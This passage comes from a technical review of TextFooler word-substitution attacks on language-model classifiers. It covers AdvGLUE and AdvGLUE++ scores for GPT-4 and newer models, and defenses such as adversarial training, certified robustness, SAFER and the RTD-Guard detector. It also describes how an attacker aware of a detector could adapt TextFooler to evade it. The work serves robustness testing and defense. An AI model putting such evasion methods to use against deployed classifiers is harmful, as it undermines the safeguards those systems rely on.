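| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 55.47 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 51.95 |

The last three rows show robust training methods. SMART and FreeLB train a model to resist small shifts in its word vectors, while InfoBERT adds training terms from information theory. Only SMART beat ordinary RoBERTa on these items. FreeLB scored 4.6 points below RoBERTa here and only 0.3 points above it on AdvGLUE as a whole, although Wang and colleagues call it, like SMART, "particularly helpful".

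Small gaps in this table could be due to chance. Each task counts equally in the average, but QQP has only 42 TextFooler items and RTE only 43, so changing a single answer on either moves the average by about half a point.

The selection of items is a bigger problem for comparing models. Every item had to fool BERT and RoBERTa, which puts both at a disadvantage, even though Wang and colleagues tested separately trained copies. RoBERTa with SMART may have gained some of its six points by differing more from the surrogates. A fresh attack on the SMART model would show how much of the gain was real. Wang and colleagues defend the method by pointing to ELECTRA, which did worse than RoBERTa even though it was not a surrogate. This is good evidence that the items expose weaknesses shared by several models, but the surrogates are still at a disadvantage.

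### GPT-4 and AdvGLUE++

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports their scores on AdvGLUE's hidden test set. With the best of three prompts, GPT-4 averaged 78.41% and GPT-3.5 averaged 67.37%. The best model on AdvGLUE's leaderboard at the time scored 65.77%. On the TextFooler items, GPT-4 was wrong 24.87% of the time and GPT-3.5 was wrong 30.31% of the time.

*DecodingTrust* calls these error rates attack success rates, but they include errors that the model would have made without any attack. GPT-4 made errors on about 12% of the original texts that were altered to create AdvGLUE. If the originals of the TextFooler items were typical of these texts, the attack caused only about half of GPT-4's errors on those items.

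The prompt can also affect accuracy more than the attack does. With a more detailed task description, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 81.99% to 56.16% on the altered QQP pairs and from 85.43% to 61.06% on the unaltered pairs. A chatbot's scores on the same fixed set are therefore comparable only if the prompts match.

Examples made against BERT may miss the weaknesses of newer models, so the *DecodingTrust* team built a second set, AdvGLUE++. They ran TextFooler and four other word-level attacks against three open chatbots of the time, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B. These models generate text instead of scoring a fixed list of labels, so the attacks used the probability that the model would answer with each label. GPT-4 did much worse on the results:

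| Source of the examples | GPT-4 accuracy (%) | GPT-4 errors on TextFooler examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE | 78.18 | 24.87 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Alpaca | 55.64 | 40.89 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against Vicuna | 58.99 | 57.21 |
| AdvGLUE++, made against StableVicuna | 63.34 | 28.90 |

TextFooler produced the most transferable examples of the five attacks when Vicuna was the surrogate, but not with the other two surrogates. How well an attack transfers evidently depends a lot on the model used to make the examples.

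Some of GPT-4's lower accuracy may come from wrong labels. *DecodingTrust* describes no vote by human annotators for AdvGLUE++, and AdvGLUE's workers had rejected most of the TextFooler examples they saw. GPT-4 got only 23.14% of the Alpaca-made QQP items right, where guessing would give about 50%. If a word swap changes the meaning of one of two matching questions, the correct answer becomes "not equivalent", but that answer is scored as wrong. GPT-4 may also share some of Alpaca's mistakes. Without human labels for these items, there is no way to tell how much each explanation contributes.

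### The newest models tested

Researchers still use AdvGLUE++. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) used it to test versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen-2.5 that had been compressed to save memory. They measured robustness as the drop in accuracy from GLUE to AdvGLUE++, and found that compression generally improved it. However, a smaller drop indicates better robustness only if accuracy on GLUE has held up, because a model that guesses on both sets also shows almost no drop.

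The newest models with published scores on both sets are in Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), *aiXamine*, which evaluates more than 120 models. No current frontier model appears to have a score. The paper's tables list "GPT-5", "Claude-4.5" and "Gemini 3", but its appendix shows that these were smaller versions: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. The latest of these tests was on Gemini 3 Flash, in December 2025. These are averages over the five tasks, worked out from the paper's score for each task:

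| Model | AdvGLUE (%) | AdvGLUE++ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 68.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 77.9 | 61.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1 | 54.1 |

These scores combine all the attacks, so they do not show how the models did on TextFooler's examples alone. They are also not comparable with GPT-4's 78.41%, because Deniz and colleagues used only 576 AdvGLUE items, the same number as in the public development set without one of its two MNLI portions.

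One of the paper's main findings from these tests is doubtful. Llama 3.1 8B scored 56.9% across the two sets, but a version trained to imitate the larger model DeepSeek-R1 scored only 2.6%. Deniz and colleagues attribute this to a collapse in robustness caused by the training method. Random guessing would score about 47%, so the low score more likely means that the model rarely gave an answer in a usable form.

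New word-substitution attacks are mostly run on other models and tests. *PivotAttack* (2026) targets Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, among other models, but only in versions with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, but on reading, common-sense and mathematics questions instead of AdvGLUE.

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) runs TextFooler directly but defines the attack success rate differently from TextAttack. It divides the successes by all test texts, including those the model got wrong before the attack. By that formula, the TextAttack run with 128 successes on 200 texts would have a success rate of 64%, not 81.5%.

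### Leaked answers and old examples

AdvGLUE's development set has been public since 2021, so its items and labels may be in newer models' training data, and a high score could reflect memorization instead of robustness. The hidden test set is safer, but the top entry on AdvGLUE's leaderboard dates from July 2022, so model developers seem to have largely stopped submitting results.

Even hidden items offer only partial protection, because Wang and colleagues made them from GLUE's development sets, whose texts and labels are public. A TextFooler item in AdvGLUE keeps the original label and at least 85% of the original words. A model that has memorized the original could therefore give the right answer without understanding the changed words. To avoid this, researchers would have to alter texts written after the model's training ended.

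Leaks might also explain some odd results on AdvGLUE++. On its MNLI items, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 27.62%, which is worse than guessing among three labels, while the much smaller Qwen3.5 4B scored 60.24%. Most models did far worse on these items than on AdvGLUE's MNLI items, but Qwen3.5 4B did better, having scored 51.24% on AdvGLUE's. Its training data may have included the answers, or it may tend to predict a label that is common in the set.

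Examples made against BERT can still cause errors in newer models, but AdvGLUE has little room left to separate the best ones. Wang and colleagues estimated human accuracy by comparing one random worker's label with the majority label, and Gemini 3 Flash now comes close to it on every task:

| Task | One human worker (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87 | 85.1 |
| MNLI | 89 | 86.8 |
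| RTE | 92 | 90.1 |
| QNLI | 85 | 81.8 |
| QQP | 89 | 83.3 |

The comparison is rough, since the human figures leave out the distracting-text and human-written items, and each worker's own vote counts toward the majority. But many of the model's remaining errors are probably on texts that people also find ambiguous. A score near the human level shows that a model does not have most of the weaknesses of BERT and RoBERTa, if the answers were not in its training data. The score gives little information about the model's own weaknesses, which TextFooler could find only by attacking that model directly.

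## Testing a defense against TextFooler

A defense is a change to a classifier, or a check placed in front of it, meant to make attacks fail. To test one, researchers run TextFooler against the defended model and an undefended copy, then compare the two models' after-attack accuracy. They also need to measure the defended model's accuracy on ordinary text, because some defenses make a model harder to fool but worse at its task.

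### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds successful adversarial examples to the training data under their original labels. In a preliminary test of this defense, Jin and colleagues attacked the MR and SNLI training sets, added the examples that had fooled BERT, retrained BERT on the larger sets and then ran TextFooler on it. After-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI.

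In the TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues report a much larger gain for an LSTM trained on 3,000 sentences from SST-2. Its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. That loss also lowered its accuracy under weaker attacks, such as from 64.57% to 55.75% under HotFlip, which uses the model's internals to choose word swaps.

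In their paper on TFAdjusted, Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to the 9,595 MR training sentences and trained BERT five times from different random starting points. On average, these models were about as robust as models trained on the original sentences alone, with no significant gain.

In the LSTM experiment, TextAttack replaced the ordinary texts with attacked versions and periodically made new ones against the current model. Both BERT experiments instead added a fixed set of examples made against an earlier model, so the new model was trained on the earlier model's weaknesses, while the next attack searched for weaknesses in the new model. Replacing the ordinary texts probably also explains much of the LSTM's loss of accuracy on them.

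The two BERT experiments used nearly the same method but got different results on MR. Morris and colleagues saw robustness vary widely between training runs, and suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained only one model per dataset and got an increase in robustness by chance. This is plausible, because separately trained copies of BERT can differ greatly under the same attack. The average that Morris and colleagues took over five runs is better evidence, and it suggests that adding a fixed set of TextFooler examples does little for BERT's robustness on MR.

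Making new examples throughout training is slow with TextFooler. In *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021), TextFooler took 17,268 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while the paper's own attack, A2T, took 5,988 seconds. A2T ranks all the words at once from the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how sensitive the model's error is to each word's vector, instead of sending one query per word. It also replaces USE with a smaller model. Before each pass through the training data, A2T makes new examples equal in number to 20% of the training set.

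These are the results for BERT. The last column gives the trained model's accuracy on 1,000 saved TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT.

| Dataset | A2T success rate, before → after training (%) | TextFooler success rate, before → after training (%) | Accuracy on saved TextFooler examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9 → 12.7 | 85.0 → 66.0 | 94.0 |
| MR | 20.9 → 13.2 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 57.6 |
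| Yelp | 25.4 → 11.5 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 87.2 |
| SNLI | 53.3 → 15.6 | 97.5 → 92.2 | 42.0 |

Accuracy on ordinary text stayed within about half a point of its original level. The training protected BERT well against A2T, but it gave very little protection against TextFooler except on IMDB. A2T has strict constraints, so its examples probably cover few of the swaps TextFooler can make.

Accuracy on the saved examples makes the defense look stronger than it is. On Yelp, the trained model classified 87.2% of them correctly, yet a new TextFooler attack succeeded slightly more often than it had before the training. The training may also explain little of that accuracy. TextFooler's examples transfer poorly between models, so a second ordinary BERT might also have classified many of them correctly, but Yoo and Qi do not report that comparison.

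### Eleven defenses under the same limits

Papers on defenses often set different limits on the attack, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven defenses for BERT under the same limits. The attacker could try at most 50 substitutes per word and change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% in an IMDB review. It also had to keep USE similarity at 0.84 or higher and make no more than 50 queries per word of text.

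This is the after-attack accuracy for some of the defenses:

| Defense | TextFooler, AG News (%) | TextFooler, IMDB (%) | BERT-Attack, AG News (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 10.3 | 27.2 |
| Adversarial examples added to training data | 38.6 | 19.0 | 42.9 |
| FreeLB | 31.6 | 29.4 | 43.9 |
| InfoBERT | 31.8 | 19.2 | 42.4 |
| SAFER | 31.8 | 39.5 | 39.3 |
| RanMASK | 37.9 | 22.0 | 49.5 |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5 | 45.3 | 41.8 |

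FreeLB++, the team's own version of FreeLB, removes the limit on the size of the shifts in the word vectors and takes more steps to find the shifts that most increase the model's error. It had the best results against TextFooler on both datasets and was slightly more accurate than undefended BERT on ordinary text. However, it did worse than ordinary FreeLB against BERT-Attack on AG News, which a test with TextFooler alone would not have shown.

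Each limit can change how good a defense looks:

- **Substitutes per word.** Undefended BERT's accuracy fell as the attacker got more substitutes, then leveled off at around 50. A test with only a few would have overstated its robustness. Li and colleagues did not repeat this check on the defended models, which might level off at a different number.
- **Changed words.** A defense may only force the attacker to change more words. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training raised the average share of changed words on MR from 16.7% to 21.0%. A limit of 20% would have turned many successful attacks on the trained model into failures and made the defense look stronger.
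- **Queries.** On IMDB, TextFooler used an average of 488 queries per review against undefended BERT and 1,702 against SAFER. The limit of 50 per word allows about 10,400 for an average review. If it had been 1,000 in total, SAFER would probably have scored higher, while undefended BERT's score would have changed little.

A strict query limit may be realistic, for example when a service charges for each query, but the resulting score applies only to attackers under that limit.

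### Certified robustness

A certificate guarantees that no combination of substitutions from a defined set changes the model's prediction. For a text x with words x_1 to x_L, let S(x, i) be the set of words allowed at position i, including the original word. The texts that an attacker can form are

B(x) = {(w_1, …, w_L) : w_i ∈ S(x, i) for every i}

A model f is robust at x, whose true label is y, if f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x), the set of versions of x that the allowed word substitutions can produce. Checking every version one by one is impossible, because the median IMDB review has 10^31 of them under the substitutions allowed in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019).

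Jia and colleagues instead used interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates how far the model's output could move:

1. For each position, find the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the vectors of the allowed words. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. Calculate the lowest and highest values that the first layer of the network could produce from anything in the boxes.
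3. Use those ranges as the input to the next layer, and continue until every label has a range of possible scores.
4. Certify the text if the lowest possible score for the true label is above the highest possible score for every other label.

The boxes also contain points that match no real word, so IBP can fail to certify a robust text. In an invented example, a one-word text has three allowed words, with vectors (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.3). The model predicts "positive", the true label, if the two coordinates add up to more than 0.4. The sums are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6, so the prediction never changes. But the box runs from 0.2 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. IBP cannot certify the text because the lowest sum in the box is 0.3, which is not above 0.4.

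To keep the ranges narrow, Jia and colleagues trained their models to minimize

(1 − κ) × (loss on x) + κ × (upper bound on the loss over B(x))

where κ sets the weight of the worst case and rises during training. The resulting models had 75% accuracy under attack on both IMDB and SNLI. Ordinary models had 8% and 41%, and models trained on extra texts with substituted words had 35% and 71%. These figures come from an attack, so the certified shares can only be the same or lower.

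IBP works best on shallow networks because the ranges it computes widen at each layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable IBP result for BERT.

Randomized smoothing does work with BERT because it needs only the model's answers. SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, uses it as follows:

1. Give each word a noise set of related words.
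2. Make many copies of the text, drawing each word at random from its noise set.
3. Classify all the copies and return the most common label.
4. Calculate how far the allowed substitutions could shift each label's share of the votes.
5. Certify the text if the leading label would still win after the largest possible shift.

The possible shift depends on how much the noise sets overlap. Suppose an attacker swaps k words, and at each swapped position the old and new words have noise sets of equal size that share a fraction r_i of their members. No label's share of the votes can then change by more than

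q = 1 − r_1 × r_2 × … × r_k

The leading label's share could fall by q while the runner-up's rises by q, so the lead must be greater than 2q. With three swaps and 95% overlap, q is about 0.14, and a lead of 29 percentage points is enough. With 20 swaps, q is 0.64, so 2q is more than 1 and no lead is large enough. Because the shares are estimated from a sample of copies, the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

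Larger noise sets can overlap more, but they also bring in words with different meanings. In the 2022 paper's tests, SAFER's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased. That paper promotes a rival method, CISS, and reports certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp for it. In Li and colleagues' tests, SAFER's accuracy on ordinary AG News items was 94.3%, almost the same as undefended BERT's 94.5%, so the loss of accuracy seems to depend heavily on the settings.

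### Combining a certificate with an attack

A certificate and an attack together bound a model's robust accuracy, the share of texts it classifies correctly under every allowed substitution. In a hypothetical example, a model classifies 860 of 1,000 texts correctly. A certificate covers 600 of those 860, and an attack limited to the same substitutions breaks 180, so the model's robust accuracy is between 60% and 68%.

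The 600 certified texts are robust, so robust accuracy is at least 60%. The attack broke 180 others, which leaves at most 680 robust texts, or 68%. The remaining 80 correctly classified texts are undecided, since the certificate may be too conservative or the attack may have missed a combination that works. A better certificate would narrow the range between the two limits from below, and a better attack from above. If the attack ever breaks a certified text, either the code has an error or the attack used a substitution that the certificate does not cover.

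The standard TextFooler often makes substitutions that the certificate doesn't cover. Jia and colleagues allowed at most eight neighbors per word and filtered them with a language model, while TextFooler considers up to 50 and has a loose similarity threshold. Suppose TextFooler breaks 350 of the 860 texts in the example, including some certified ones. Accuracy under attack is then 51%, which is below the supposed minimum of 60%. The certificate is still correct for the substitutions it covers, but it doesn't set a minimum for TextFooler's wider set. The 51% isn't a maximum for the narrower set either, because some of the broken texts may be robust to those substitutions. To get a valid range, researchers have to restrict TextFooler to substitutions that the certificate covers.

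Li and colleagues measured how much a shared synonym list helps a defense. They normally gave the attacker and the defender lists built from different word vectors. When SAFER used the attacker's list instead, its after-attack accuracy on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. They recommend testing without a shared list, because a real attacker can choose any synonyms. That is the right test of practical protection, but SAFER's certificate only covers substitutes from a list known in advance. RanMASK hides words at random, so its guarantee depends on how many words the attacker changes, whatever the substitutes.

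### S-GBT

In *S-GBT*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) report "certified robust accuracy" of up to 90.7%, but this figure is accuracy under attack. They did not test TextFooler. They attacked LSTMs and convolutional networks, not BERT, using PWWS, PSO (which searches with a group of altered texts) and a genetic attack.

An earlier method, GBM, trains a model so that its output changes slowly when its word vectors change. S-GBT also limits how quickly that rate of change can vary. For a change δ in the input vectors, the paper proves that an output F moves by at most

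Σ_j M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ_j,k T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|

M_j is the largest rate at which F can change with coordinate j, and T_jk limits how quickly those rates vary. According to the paper, adding T gives tighter certificates, but the second sum in its formula can only loosen them. The first sum is already a valid limit by itself because M_j covers every point between the original and altered inputs. S-GBT may still help in practice if training with T makes the model harder to attack.

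The size of any practical gain is unclear. The 90.7% figure is for a convolutional network under PSO on Yahoo! Answers, a topic classification dataset, where GBM scored 67.3%. Bouri and colleagues define accuracy under attack as a share of the texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The S-GBT network classified only 63.3% of ordinary texts correctly, so it would withstand the attack on about 57% of all texts.

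If GBM's score of 67.3% uses the same definition, its share of all texts is about 49%, and S-GBT did better. But some of the comparison figures appear to use a different definition, because the paper's scores for IBP on IMDB, about 76% for the convolutional network, are close to the 75% that Jia and colleagues reported as a share of all texts. If GBM's score is also a share of all texts, GBM did better than S-GBT.

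### Detecting altered texts

A detector is meant to catch adversarial examples without changing the classifier. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector that uses a version of ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced. ELECTRA scores how likely each token (a word or part of one) is to be a replacement, and RTD-Guard masks the five highest-scoring tokens. It then compares the classifier's confidence in its original answer before and after masking. If the confidence changes by more than about 0.3, RTD-Guard flags the text as adversarial.

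In one news item, TextFooler-style word swaps turned "fraud squad chief" into "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier's label changed from Sci/Tech to World. After masking, the label returned to Sci/Tech with 96% confidence.

RTD-Guard detected 97.5% of TextFooler's examples on AG News, 98.5% on IMDB and 99.1% on Yelp, with the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary texts by mistake. If attacks were rare, most of the flagged texts would be ordinary. For example, if 10 of 1,000 texts were adversarial, the detector would flag nearly all 10 but also about 99 ordinary texts.

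### Attacks adapted to the defense

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard on examples made without the detector in place, so the attacker had no reason to avoid it. Because TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, undoing a few swaps can easily restore the correct label. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could keep swapping words until the model still gave the wrong answer with five tokens masked. ELECTRA is publicly available, so the attacker could also use it to reject conspicuous substitutes. Such an attack might succeed less often or damage the meaning more, but the published detection rates do not measure how well RTD-Guard would resist it.

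A defense can also beat TextFooler by hiding the confidence scores that guide its search. SAFER can combine the results for random copies of a text by averaging the model's scores or by counting votes. Li and colleagues found that SAFER's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 31.8% with averaging and 78.6% with voting, although its accuracy on ordinary text was 94.3% with either method. With voting, nearly all the copies often agree, so a swap that makes the model slightly less certain may not change the vote count, and TextFooler leaves the word unchanged.

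Voting makes the attack harder for someone who sees only the votes. But an attacker with a copy of the model could run TextFooler on the averaged scores, then try the altered texts on the voting version. Li and colleagues did not test this, but they think comparing voting defenses with others may be unfair, and they recommend averaging when researchers want to show that a defense works. A stronger test would also give the attacker full knowledge of the defense and let them change TextFooler's search, stopping rule and substitutes to get around it.
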